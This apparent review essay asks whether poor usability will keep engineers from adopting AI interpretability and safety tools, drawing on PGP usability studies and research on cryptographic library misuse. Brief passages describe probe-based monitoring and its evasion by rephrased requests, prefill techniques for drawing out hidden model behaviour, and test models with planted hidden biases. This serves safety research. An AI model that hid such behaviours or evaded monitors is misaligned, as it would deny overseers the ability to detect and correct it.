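# Why Johnny Can't Encrypt, applied to AI: will poor usability keep engineers from adopting interpretability and safety tools?

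## What did the PGP study show, and which AI tools is the question now about?

Usable security is the branch of computer science that studies how people use, misuse or ignore the software that protects their data. Much of the field goes back to *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), a laboratory study in which most of a small group of email users failed to send an encrypted message with PGP 5.0, although the program's cryptography was sound. Whitten and Tygar argued that strong cryptography doesn't protect people who forget to press the encrypt button or give up because the keys are too confusing. "Johnny" has since stood for the confused ordinary user.

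A similar worry now applies to AI. Researchers have built tools to inspect the inside of AI models, test their behavior, and block harmful requests and answers. These tools do little good if engineers with a release date never adopt them (non-use) or use them wrongly (misuse). People cite the PGP study for both failures, so it matters what Whitten and Tygar measured.

### How public-key encryption works

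PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), released in 1991, uses public-key encryption to scramble email so that only the intended reader can understand it. Each user's computer generates two linked keys, which are long strings of digits. Users can share the public key with anyone but keep the private key to themselves. Only the private key can decrypt what the matching public key has encrypted, so to write to Bob in secret, Alice must encrypt her message with Bob's public key. If she used her own public key, only she could read the message. Alice can also sign a message with her private key, and anyone who has her public key can then check that she sent it and that nobody changed it. People swap public keys by email or through a public directory called a key server. Bob still needs a way to be sure that the key labelled "Alice" is really hers.

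### What Whitten and Tygar did

Whitten and Tygar chose PGP 5.0 because it had a decent graphical interface by the standards of consumer software and its makers advertised it as cryptography for novices. They wanted to test the hypothesis that ordinary interface design is not enough for security. If novices failed even with this program, the hypothesis was probably right.

Whitten and Tygar began with a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators step through a program as if they were beginners and note where a beginner would probably go wrong. Many of the problems they found were misleading pictures and words. An ordinary lock opens and closes with the same key, so PGP's padlocks and keys could lead users to believe they can always decrypt whatever they have encrypted. The icon for signing was a quill pen, which gives no hint that a signature comes from a private key. PGP 5.0 also handled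 two types of key that did not always work together, and the fullest explanation of this was in a 132-page manual. Before deleting any key, the program asked only whether the user really wanted to delete "these items". A deleted public key can usually be fetched again, but losing a private key with no backup makes every message encrypted for it permanently unreadable.

Whitten and Tygar acknowledged that a walkthrough rests on the evaluators' judgement, so they also ran a test with twelve experienced email users. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted email. This required generating a key pair, making the public key available, fetching the team members' public keys, and signing and encrypting with the right keys. Participants had the manuals and a short lesson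 in the email program. They could also write to the team for help, and the experimenter answered in character with the least informative reply a real colleague could plausibly give.

Four of the twelve participants sent the whole team a correctly encrypted message, two of them only after fairly explicit hints by email.

Three people sent the secret with no encryption at all, each while exploring the program to see how it worked. Two of them noticed at once. The third seemed to think that encryption happened by itself, and he never did find out how to encrypt. (Whitten and Tygar's conclusion is looser than their results here, since it describes all three as believing they had encrypted.)

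The other eleven found the encryption function, though one needed more than half an hour. Seven of them encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so nobody on the team could read it, and only two of the seven corrected the mistake in time. An eighth generated a key pair for each team member and encrypted with those. All eight had worked out how to use the buttons and icons. They made these mistakes because they did not know whose key does what, and some stayed confused even after repeated replies saying that the message was unreadable.

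### A definition of usability for security

Whitten and Tygar wanted a standard stricter than "pleasant to use". By their definition, a security program counts as usable when its intended users

1. reliably learn which security tasks they need to perform,
2. can work out how to perform them,
3. do not make dangerous errors, and
4. are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it.

A program can be quick and attractive and still fail this test. PGP failed on the first count because some participants never realised that they needed other people's keys, and on the third because three participants leaked the itinerary.

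Whitten and Tygar also named five properties that make security harder to design for than, say, word processing. The first is the unmotivated user. People sit down to send email and want protection while they do it, so they can easily put off learning about security or assume that it is working. The second is abstraction. Security often depends on abstract rules about who may see what, and Whitten and Tygar remarked that programmers take such rules for granted, while other people may find them alien.

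The third property is lack of feedback. The state of a security system is complicated and hard to summarise, and the right setting depends on what the user wants, which the software cannot determine. The barn door property is named after the proverb about locking the door after the horse has gone. Once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, nobody can be certain that an attacker has not read it. The last is the weakest link property. An attacker needs only one mistake, so users cannot safely learn by trial and error as they might with a spreadsheet. All three leaks in the test happened through such mistakes.

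### What the study leaves open

Later retellings tend to omit two limits of the study. First, it was not a test of developers. Whitten and Tygar chose the twelve participants to resemble the general population of email users. A few were programmers by profession, but before the test none could describe the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography. Whitten and Tygar wrote that PGP 5.0 was simple to use for people who already understood the basic ideas. Second, the sample was small. If we treat the twelve as a random sample, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 10% and 65%. This imprecision is less important because the study aimed to find severe problems, such as the mistake that seven participants made, rather than to estimate a rate.

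The other limit is that the test measured whether people could use PGP when told to, not whether they would adopt it. The instructions explicitly asked for a signed and encrypted email, so participants did not have to notice for themselves that the itinerary needed protection. Whitten and Tygar discussed this drawback in their account of the method. For the fourth part of the definition, they inferred from participants' visible frustration that most would not have kept using the program. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not follow up with the participants to check it.

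Within those limits, the result has held up. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) tested PGP 9, a much more automated version, on six novices. A step-by-step wizard made creating keys easy, and everyone could decrypt because the program did it automatically. But none of the six managed to encrypt or sign a message. The interface didn't show, before sending, whether a message would be encrypted, and people kept clicking on the toolbar of a different encryption system because they didn't realise PGP was running in the background. This was only a pilot study, but six failures out of six are hard to attribute to chance.

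Nine years later Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They asked ten pairs of friends, all students, to exchange encrypted tax details. Only one pair succeeded, and it took them the full 45 minutes. Seven pairs, including the successful one, made the old mistake of encrypting with the sender's own public key. One participant sent a friend his private key and its password, which defeats the purpose of encrypting. The successful pair was the only one in which somebody had learned about public-key cryptography beforehand. This is a single case, but it fits Whitten and Tygar's remark about people who already know the basics. Ruoti and colleagues suggested rerunning the test with computer scientists and security professionals.

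Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Whitten and Tygar blamed interface design, or at least the idea that ordinary interface design is good enough for security. Sheng and colleagues report that the researcher Simson Garfinkel instead blamed PGP's underlying model, in which users must collect one another's keys and decide which ones to believe. On that view, a better interface would not have fixed the program. The repeat studies seem to favour Garfinkel somewhat, since the interface changed a great deal between 1999 and 2015 while the model and the typical error did not. *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, by Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues, also describes some direct evidence. Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested a prototype that managed keys automatically, and concluded that people could easily send protected email with it. If the hard part of an AI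 tool is likewise an idea that its users must master, a better interface will not help much.

### Four explanations for not using a tool

The best field data on voluntary use of email encryption come from a large university. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) covers 37,089 users there and about 81.6 million emails. Only 5.46% of the users had ever used PGP or its main competitor, S/MIME, and 0.06% of the emails were encrypted. Even among S/MIME users who had already exchanged the necessary certificates, just 3.36% of emails were encrypted on average. The researchers attribute this partly to the continuing inconvenience of managing keys, for instance across several email programs. It could equally be that most people who could encrypt saw no reason to, and we cannot tell which from the counts alone.

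Several groups have therefore asked people directly. In *Why Doesn’t Jane Protect Her Privacy?*, Renaud, Volkamer and Renkema-Padmos described how a person goes from being aware of a threat to understanding it and then acting on it, and listed seven things that might stop them along the way. Only one of the seven is being unable to operate the tool. They interviewed 21 students and staff in Glasgow, surveyed a class of computer science students, and found support for six of the seven. They noticed no difference between the lay people and the computer scientists, so technical training may not solve the problem.

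This literature suggests four broad explanations for why people leave a protective tool alone.

The tool may be hard to use, which is the explanation people associate with *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*. Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Email*, tested PGP, S/MIME and a newer system meant to be easier, and found that managing public keys still overwhelmed people.

Or the tool may not help enough, or people may think it doesn't. Most of the 60 people Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed did not believe that secure communication tools could protect them from a powerful or knowledgeable adversary. If they were right, it would be sensible not to bother with the tools.

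A third possibility is that the user has no reason or time to use the tool. Renaud and colleagues heard from people who felt they had nothing to hide, or who assumed their email provider took care of security. In Reuter and colleagues' survey, more than 60% of email users could not have decided whether to use such encryption, because they did not know it existed.

Finally, the surrounding system may not support the tool. Encrypted email is useless if the recipient cannot read it. Abu-Salma and colleagues concluded that usability was "not the primary obstacle to adoption", and that incompatible tools with separate groups of users were a bigger one. None of their interviewees used PGP, so this is evidence about messaging apps, where the software often handled the keys. But Usman, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Distrust of big tech and a desire for privacy*, found the same obstacle in email.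 They interviewed 25 people who had chosen Proton Mail, an encrypted service with an interface much like Gmail's. The interviewees cared about privacy and could use the software, but they rarely sent encrypted messages because almost everyone they wrote to used another provider.

The four explanations resemble the factors in general theories of how people adopt technology. Usman and colleagues review two of these theories. One explains adoption by how useful and easy to use people think a technology is. The other adds factors such as social influence and "facilitating conditions", and the fourth explanation is roughly about those conditions. It is useful to keep the explanations apart because each implies a different way to change people's behaviour.

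| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The tool is hard to use | People who want the tool try it and fail; a simpler version raises use |
| The tool does not help enough | People who can work the tool drop it anyway; a simpler version changes little |
| The user has no reason or time | Use rises with a new rule or a looser deadline, although the tool stays the same |
| The surrounding system does not support the tool | Willing and able people cannot fit the tool into their setup; use rises once the platform includes it |

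The explanations overlap. Difficulty and lack of time are partly the same obstacle, because an hour of fiddling is a nuisance to someone with a free afternoon but too much for someone who has to ship tonight. A tool that gives slightly useful answers may also be worth using if it takes ten minutes, but not if it takes two days.

### The AI tools

Most of these AI tools deal with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a long stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Interpretability tools are software for inspecting or altering activations. The other tools work with a model's input and output text.

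A probe is a small classifier, trained on activations, that detects one property, such as a harmful request. In the simplest version, training produces a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation. If a prompt has *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its score is the average

(1/*n*) · (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ),

and the probe flags the prompt if the score, suitably rescaled, is above a chosen threshold. This costs very little, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a typical use. They trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Google's Gemini model, and Google has since put probes of this kind into the public product.

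A sparse autoencoder is useful when one does not know in advance what to look for. The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretation Meets Safety* that a sparse autoencoder uses an encoder to turn an activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from that list. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for a single concept, which people identify by looking at the texts that activate the feature most strongly. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* how they used one to compare a model before and after extra training that had made it misbehave. They used the features that had changed most as starting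 points for their investigation.

Doing either of these things requires access to the activations, which ordinary machine learning software does not make easy. Some libraries are built to provide it. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a well-known one, TransformerLens, lets a researcher store, change, remove or replace activations while a model runs. A common use is activation patching, in which you run a model on two prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that spot in the model probably matters for the answer. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out that TransformerLens offers one consistent interface but needs manual work for each new model design and can differ numerically from the original model, whereas another library, NNsight, keeps the original behaviour but lacks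 a standard interface across models. *PatchLens* (2026) presents a web page on which a non-expert can patch an activation without writing code, by dragging it from one prompt to another.

Safety evaluations test whether a model or product behaves harmfully or against its developer's intentions. One tool for running them is Petri, which Anthropic launched as open source in October 2025. An "auditor" model plays out a range of scenarios with the model under test, and a "judge" model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to check whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

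A guardrail is a filter or rule around a deployed model that blocks or changes unwanted inputs and outputs. Often it is a second language model that reads the conversation and intervenes when, for example, a user asks for help breaking into a company's network. Alfano, Stein and colleagues call this a text monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They contrast it with a probe, which can do the same job using the deployed model's internal activations. Text monitors can be precise, but they add cost and delay. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with an equally capable second model could double the cost.

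The last kind of tool is used for alignment audits, which investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) divides audit tools into black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box tools such as sparse autoencoders, which also read or change its internals. One black-box technique is to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which sometimes brings out things it would otherwise avoid saying. Some tools add scaffolding, which is code that makes choices the user would otherwise have to make, such as which opening words to try. An auditor might use black-box or white-box tools to find out whether a model secretly favours one country, one of the behaviours planted in the study's test models. The kinds of tool overlap, and the study also includes Petri as an audit tool.

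### Who is supposed to use them

"Engineers" here covers at least three groups. Specialists are interpretability and safety researchers, who build most of these tools and are the main users of the libraries and sparse autoencoders. Lab engineers train models and run them for customers, and they would have to make a probe work inside the serving software for it to monitor live traffic. Product developers are programmers who build on finished models, and they mostly encounter safety evaluations and guardrails. Many of them rent a model over the internet and receive only text from it, so they can't use white-box tools, however easy those tools become. For these developers, the fourth explanation applies before the first becomes relevant.

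Whitten and Tygar's five properties fit these groups unevenly. The unmotivated user property describes specialists poorly, because reading activations is their job. It fits product developers much better, because they want to finish a working assistant on deadline and run safety tests on the side. Abstraction should be less of an obstacle for all three groups than it was for PGP's users, since programmers routinely write rules. Still, Alfano and colleagues note that defending a computer system is often hard to distinguish from attacking it.

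The other three properties seem to carry over well. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones, but the scores still look normal, which is the feedback problem again. An answer that explains how to attack a power plant can't be taken back once the user has read it, so Alfano and colleagues score every token while the model is still writing. Attackers can also keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little to stop this.

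Hardly anyone has tested the usability of these tools the way the Johnny study tested PGP. Lee and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 70 works on interpretability and safety, say that how to present results to people who must make safety decisions "remains underexplored". The available evidence is testimony from people who build the tools. Alfano and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, name three problems that keep probes from wide adoption. First, probes on their own have been less accurate than a second language model. Second, it is often unclear whether a probe is reacting to a harmful request or to the harmless reply that follows it. Third, constant monitoring is practical only if someone builds the probe into the software that runs the model, and earlier teams that did this had not openly released their code.

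The first two of these complaints mean that the tool does not help enough, and the third is about the surrounding system. None is about difficulty of use, but I would not read too much into that, because Alfano and colleagues were introducing a probe designed to solve these three problems and did not interview or observe any engineers.

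## Do programmers misuse security tools as ordinary users do?

The participants in the PGP study were email users, and designers of cryptographic libraries long expected programmers to do better. A library is ready-made code that other programs call. Apps that encrypt data usually rely on one because writing encryption from scratch is difficult and risky. If programmers make the same kind of mistakes with these libraries that the email users made with PGP, technical skill alone probably won't stop engineers from misusing AI tools.

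In a 2015 conference talk, *Developers Are Users Too*, Green and Smith proposed that library designers treat ordinary developers, rather than cryptographers, as their main customers. They made the case again in *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016). They wrote that developers' mistakes had caused many recent security incidents, yet library designers tended to think of developers as experts who should know better. They thought it unrealistic to expect a typical software engineer to know every pitfall of cryptography.

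They proposed ten principles for usable security libraries. Designers should build encryption into ordinary functions so that most developers never touch it, and whatever remains should be easy to learn without expertise in cryptography and easy to use without documentation. A library should be hard to misuse, show a visible error when used wrongly, and have safe, unambiguous defaults. It should also have a testing mode, since developers will want to switch security off while they try out their programs. Finally, it should be powerful enough for real needs, fit the way developers already work, lead to code that is easy to read and update, and help developers explain problems to their own users. A library that follows these principles is misuse-resistant, meaning that the easiest way to use it is also the safe way.

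These principles began as expert advice, not as experimental results. *Don't forget your classics* (2021) notes that they build on Joshua Bloch's 2006 general guidance on interface design. In *Usability Smells*, Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019) compared the principles with the problems developers have. They read 2,491 questions about seven cryptographic libraries on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and sorted the 2,317 relevant ones into 16 kinds of problem, such as missing documentation or a lack of example code. They found signs of broken principles across the libraries, although two of the seven describe themselves as usable.

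### Mistakes in released software

Researchers had begun looking for misuse in finished products long before that. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues studied how programs other than web browsers check the identity of the servers they connect to. When a program opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate that links its name to its public key. The program must check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that the name on it matches the server it is trying to reach. Without the second check, anyone with a valid certificate for their own website can pose as PayPal.

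Georgiev and colleagues set up a fake server that offered three bad certificates, and recorded which programs connected anyway. The programs that connected included Amazon's and PayPal's software for sending customers' payment details, several online shopping carts, and Chase's Android banking app, which exposed customers' passwords to anyone running a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot. Because the study produced a list of broken products, we can't use it to estimate how common the problem was. But the researchers traced the failures to particular lines of code, so we can see what caused them. The underlying security libraries were mostly correct, but developers had misunderstood the libraries' options and return values, and some had turned the certificate checks off on purpose.

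The clearest case involves cURL, a widely used library for fetching data over the internet. Its option for checking the server's name takes a number: 0 turns the check off, 1 only checks that the certificate contains some name, and 2 checks that the name is the right one. The default, 2, is safe. Amazon's developers set the option to "true", apparently to make sure the check was on. But "true" is converted to 1, so cURL silently stopped checking that the name was right. An older version of one PayPal library had disabled all checking, and PayPal's April 2012 fix contained the same mistake as Amazon's code.

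Georgiev and colleagues called this interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), cURL's lead developer, replied on a mailing list that, as far as he understood, they based this judgment entirely on this one three-valued option. Even if so, one such option was enough to expose payment software from two large companies. A safe default therefore isn't sufficient if a conscientious developer can easily break it.

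*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) measured how common misuse was. Its static analysis tool, CryptoLint, searches code for likely flaws without running it. CryptoLint checked Android apps against six basic rules of cryptography, such as not including a fixed encryption key that anybody can extract. Of the 11,748 apps it could analyze, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule. Feichtner's *A Comparative Study of Misapplied Crypto in Android and iOS* cites similar research that found problems in 82% of the iPhone apps checked.

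The most common mistake came from a default. AES, a standard and secure encryption algorithm, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and a "mode" determines how the blocks are combined. In the simplest mode, ECB, each block *M*ᵢ is encrypted separately with the key *K*:

*C*ᵢ = *E*_K(*M*ᵢ)

Identical blocks therefore produce identical output, and an eavesdropper can see where a message repeats itself. A better mode, CBC, first mixes each block with the previous block's output:

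*C*ᵢ = *E*_K(*M*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *C*₀ is a random starting value, so the same message encrypts differently each time. On Android, a developer who asked for "AES" without naming a mode got ECB. This happened in 5,656 apps, nearly half of the total. The official documentation did not mention the default, so developers could discover it only by experimenting, searching the web or reading the source code.

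Breaking a rule does not always let an attacker do harm. ECB can be harmless for short messages that never repeat, and one library that CryptoLint flagged used encryption only to make its data hard to read. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues point out in *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) that studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps had not examined how valid or severe the findings were. So 88% is better read as the share of apps with a questionable choice than as the share that attackers could break into. Still, some of the flaws were serious. Egele and colleagues easily decrypted the traffic of a game with at least 50 million installations. They also followed an open-source password manager through two years of updates. Its author, who was clearly trying to improve the encryption, replaced ECB with CBC but used a fixed starting value, then made the starting value random but took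 it from a generator unsuitable for cryptography.

### An experiment with five libraries

Counts of flawed apps cannot show whether the library caused the flaw, because different developers choose different libraries. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by assigning each participant one of five libraries, largely at random. They emailed about 52,000 people who had contributed Python code to GitHub and ended up with 256 usable participants, most of them professional programmers. PyCrypto was the most popular of the five libraries, and M2Crypto was based on the old and notoriously awkward OpenSSL. The other three, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, were designed to be easy to use.

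Participants worked in a web browser on code for an imaginary app that would carry sensitive data through dangerous places. One group used symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. They had to create a key, store it in a password-protected file, and encrypt and decrypt a text. The other group did the equivalent with public and private keys and also had to validate a certificate. Two reviewers judged whether each solution worked and, if so, whether it was secure. A single unsafe choice made a solution insecure.

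The table gives the results for the symmetric tasks. Odds are successes per failure, scaled so that PyCrypto's equal 1. The usability score is the participants' rating out of 100, where an average product gets 68.

| Library | Designed for usability? | Odds that code works | Odds that working code is secure | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2* | 33.9 |
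| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7* | 19 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 | 40.8 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6* | 11 | 67.2 |

*Difference from PyCrypto could be due to chance.

Simpler libraries made working code far more likely to be secure. To see why, compare two ways of encrypting a message:

```python
# PyCrypto: runs without complaint, but uses ECB
ciphertext = AES.new(key).encrypt(padded_message)

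# cryptography.io, simple "recipes" layer
ciphertext = Fernet(key).encrypt(message)
```

With PyCrypto, the developer chooses the algorithm from a list that includes obsolete ones, chooses the mode, supplies the starting value, and pads the message to a whole number of blocks. If the developer leaves out the mode, PyCrypto uses ECB, which is weak. Fernet, part of cryptography.io, handles all four steps automatically and also detects tampering. In the encryption task, reviewers counted 17 obsolete algorithms, 23 weak modes and 29 fixed or missing starting values among the PyCrypto solutions. They found none of these errors in the solutions that used cryptography.io, Keyczar or PyNaCl.

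Yet Keyczar still did poorly. Its documentation was an 11-page report with a few abbreviated examples, and users were meant to create keys at the command line instead of in their code. One participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." Keyczar's users produced only 23 working solutions, and 18 of those were secure. That is an excellent rate, but they had 91 tasks to do, so about four in five ended without working, secure code. The 23 successes may also have come from unusually capable or stubborn people, which would make the library look safer than it is. Acar and colleagues suspected that in real life a developer who struggled with Keyczar would switch to something like PyCrypto, which was more pleasant to use but much less safe.

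Missing features reduced the gain even in the better libraries. Storing a key in a password-protected file requires a key derivation function, which combines the password with a random value called a salt and turns them into a key, slowly enough to hinder guessing. PyNaCl had no such function, and 17 of its users wrote their own insecure version. cryptography.io had a well-documented one, but ten people gave it a fixed salt. The documentation's example used a random salt without explaining why that mattered.

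The public-key tasks in cryptography.io mostly required a lower-level part of the library called "hazmat", for hazardous materials. On those tasks, the odds of writing secure code were about 1.5 times as high with cryptography.io as with PyCrypto, down from about 19 times. Participants did worst on certificate validation. Across the libraries, only 22.4% got it to work, and none of their solutions were secure.

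When the official documentation fell short, people searched the web. Eleven PyCrypto users protected their key with DES, an obsolete algorithm, and nine of them cited blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code as sources. Copying was a sensible way to get the job done, since solutions with pasted code had about three times the odds of working. Years of Python experience made no detectable difference to the security of their code. A background in security seemed to help a little, though this could be due to chance.

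In 78 of the 396 working solutions, the developer believed the code was secure when it wasn't. A participant in the PGP study made a similar mistake, thinking that encryption happened by itself. Insecure code usually runs as well as secure code, so nothing prompts the developer to look again.

A smaller experiment also suggests that documentation matters. Mindermann, Keck and Wagner (2018), in *How Usable are Rust Cryptography APIs?*, tested two Rust libraries, ring and rust-crypto, on 28 students. The researchers had already judged ring the more usable. It offers only encryption that detects tampering, and the compiler warns anyone who ignores a failed check. Rust-crypto had no documentation for its symmetric encryption, and its interface was hard to understand. The students nevertheless did better with rust-crypto. This may have been because it came with a complete encryption example to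 copy, while ring had none for its most difficult function when the researchers reviewed it. If so, expert review of an interface is a poor substitute for watching people use it.

Simpler interfaces helped a lot here, while three rounds of PGP software did little for email users. This is probably because an expert can make the hard decision for programmers but not for email users. Almost nobody should use ECB, so an expert can rule it out once, inside the library. But whether a key really belongs to Alice depends on the user's own circumstances, so a library can't set a default for it.

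AI tools involve both kinds of decision. A library for probes could fix how to average scores over a prompt, and most users would never need to think about it. Users would still have to choose the threshold at which a probe raises an alarm, because it depends on how many false alarms their product can tolerate. Misuse-resistant design should therefore make some parts of these tools easier to use correctly, but not others.

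### Warnings at the moment of the mistake

Replacing a popular library is slow because existing programs depend on it. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) instead added warnings to PyCrypto and left its interface unchanged. When someone ran code with an unsafe choice, the modified library printed a message that showed the problem and the line responsible. The message also included an explanation of the risk, safer code to paste in, and instructions for turning the warning off.

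Fifty-three experienced Python developers did symmetric cryptography tasks from the earlier experiment, some with ordinary PyCrypto and some with the modified version. Warnings appeared for 11 solutions, and developers made 8 of them secure. In the comparison group, 22 solutions contained mistakes that would have triggered a warning, and only one of these became secure. The difference is large, but five more people quit after seeing a warning, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 73% to about half.

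The warnings appeared for only half of the insecure solutions in their group, because the researchers had not written one for every possible mistake. The study also did not test what happens when developers see the same message every day for a year. Georgiev and colleagues describe a Python module whose documentation warned, in a bright pink box, that it did not check certificates, yet security-critical programs used it anyway. Even so, a warning seems to work better in the program's output, next to the offending line, than on a page that developers may never open.

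### When nobody asks for security

All the participants in these library experiments, like those in the PGP study, knew that they were supposed to encrypt something. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) designed a study to remove this limitation in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* They gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration and login code for a social network. Such code has to store passwords, but it should never store them in plain text. The safe method is to add a different random value, called a salt, to each user's password and then store a hash, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the database then still has to guess the passwords one by one.

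Half of the students were told to store the passwords securely. The other half were told only that the study was about the usability of programming frameworks, and they stored the passwords in plain text. Some students in this second group worked with Spring, a framework with a ready-made tool for secure storage, but the tool did not help because they had to think of using it. Some students who understood secure storage did not apply it, and many of those who tried to store passwords securely used outdated methods.

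This is a failure of the first part of Whitten and Tygar's definition, that people know which security tasks they need to perform. A better interface to the password tool would not have fixed it. Security was secondary to the goal these students cared about, and most of them got the login working first and thought about security afterwards, if at all. Naiakshina and colleagues wanted to test a framework that stores passwords safely unless the developer opts out, but they couldn't find one. It would be hard to build, since a framework cannot easily distinguish a password from other text.

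*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), which reviews the later experiments, reports that freelance developers, like students, did not consider security unless prompted. Developers who believed they were coding for a company also seldom stored passwords securely without a prompt. Carelessness about an imaginary website may therefore not fully explain the students' behavior.

### What this says about work in a company

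Short experiments are good at isolating causes. When Acar and colleagues gave similar people the same task with different libraries, the large differences in security had to come mainly from the libraries and their documentation. That conclusion probably holds in companies too, since their programmers would face the same bad defaults.

The absolute rates may not generalize to ordinary work. Fewer than 1% of the people Acar and colleagues emailed became usable participants. They were unpaid and somewhat more active on GitHub than average, and they worked alone on code that no one would review or release. A company might catch many of these errors before release, or a tight deadline might produce more. Small encryption tasks also hide the problem that Naiakshina and colleagues found, because participants can see from the task that security matters.

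Evidence from real products fills part of this gap. Amazon and PayPal shipped broken certificate checks to customers even though they could afford code review and testing. In an older competition described by Naiakshina and colleagues, nine teams of professional developers had 30 hours to build a web application. Security features that worked automatically prevented flaws, but the frameworks' support for safe password storage mostly went unused because the teams had to switch it on.

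Neither kind of evidence shows much about how developers come to adopt a security tool. Acar and colleagues note that anyone who uses a cryptographic library has already recognized the need for encryption and decided not to write their own. Their participants didn't make that choice, because the researchers made it for them.

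## Why do developers leave security tools unused?

Static analysis tools are better than cryptographic libraries for studying how developers decide whether to use a security tool. An app that encrypts data needs encryption code from somewhere, but developers can easily skip scanning a program for flaws because it runs just as well without the scan.

When developers skip security tools, serious flaws can go unnoticed for years. In 2014 the free scanner cppcheck found a flaw in the X Window System, which draws the windows on many Unix and Linux computers. The flaw had been in the code since 1991 and could have given an ordinary user full control of some machines. *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) points out that several tools could have found it even before cppcheck appeared in 2009. Apparently nobody working on X had used them.

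### What developers complain about

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Sixteen were professionals at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The developers described their past experience with static analysis tools, and most of them then ran one while thinking aloud. Finally, they sketched or described the tool they would like to have.

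All 20 thought the tools were worth using. Even so, most of them had run into problems:

| Problem | Developers who described it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Results are hard to understand | 19 |
| The tool is hard to customize | 17 |
| The tool does not fit the way they work | 15 |
| Output is badly presented, with too many warnings | 14 |
| The tool gives little support for teamwork | 9 |

One developer scrolled through a long list of warnings, called it "a bunch of junk to sift through", and lost interest. Another developer's tool marked a line as bad but didn't explain why or show what to write instead. The most common difficulty was that tools offered no fix, or only a clumsy one. Several people disliked leaving their code to view results in a separate window, and one said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it."

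Johnson and colleagues interviewed only people who had used these tools, so the study leaves out anyone who had never heard of them.

Many of these complaints recur in later research. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 recent papers on security scanners. More than two-thirds mentioned false alarms (warnings about harmless code), nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common problem, poor output. Slow setup and the manual work of fixing each flaw followed. These figures measure how often researchers mention a problem, not how many developers leave a tool unused because of it.

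The review also describes how use tends to fade. A team chooses a scanner and sets it up, finds that it needs regular attention, and runs it less and less until it serves no purpose. A team that doesn't use a tool may therefore have tried it and given up.

False alarms also make people distrust correct warnings. *An Empirical Analysis of Practitioners' Perspectives on Security Tool Integration into DevOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and Babar, 2021) is based on 31 webinars. In DevOps, teams release software quickly and often. Speakers said that engineers who see many false alarms assume the remaining warnings are wrong too, and ignore them. They also complained of scans that take hours when a release takes minutes. Some speakers worked for companies that sell newer products, so they had a reason to call the older tools outdated.

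A survey in Germany had more favorable results. Piskachev, Dziwok and colleagues (2022) report in *How far are German companies in improving security* that 114 of 220 respondents used static analysis tools in 2019. Of these users, 57% said there were many false alarms, but 82% found their tools fast enough and 81% said the messages helped them fix problems. In Johnson and colleagues' study, 19 of 20 developers had complained about unclear results.

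The tools may have improved in between, or people who found the messages useless may have already stopped using the tools and so were not among the 114. Either way, more than half of these users put up with frequent false alarms, so false alarms alone don't make everyone quit. Finding out how many people do quit because of them would require comparing current users with former ones.

### What a better interface could fix

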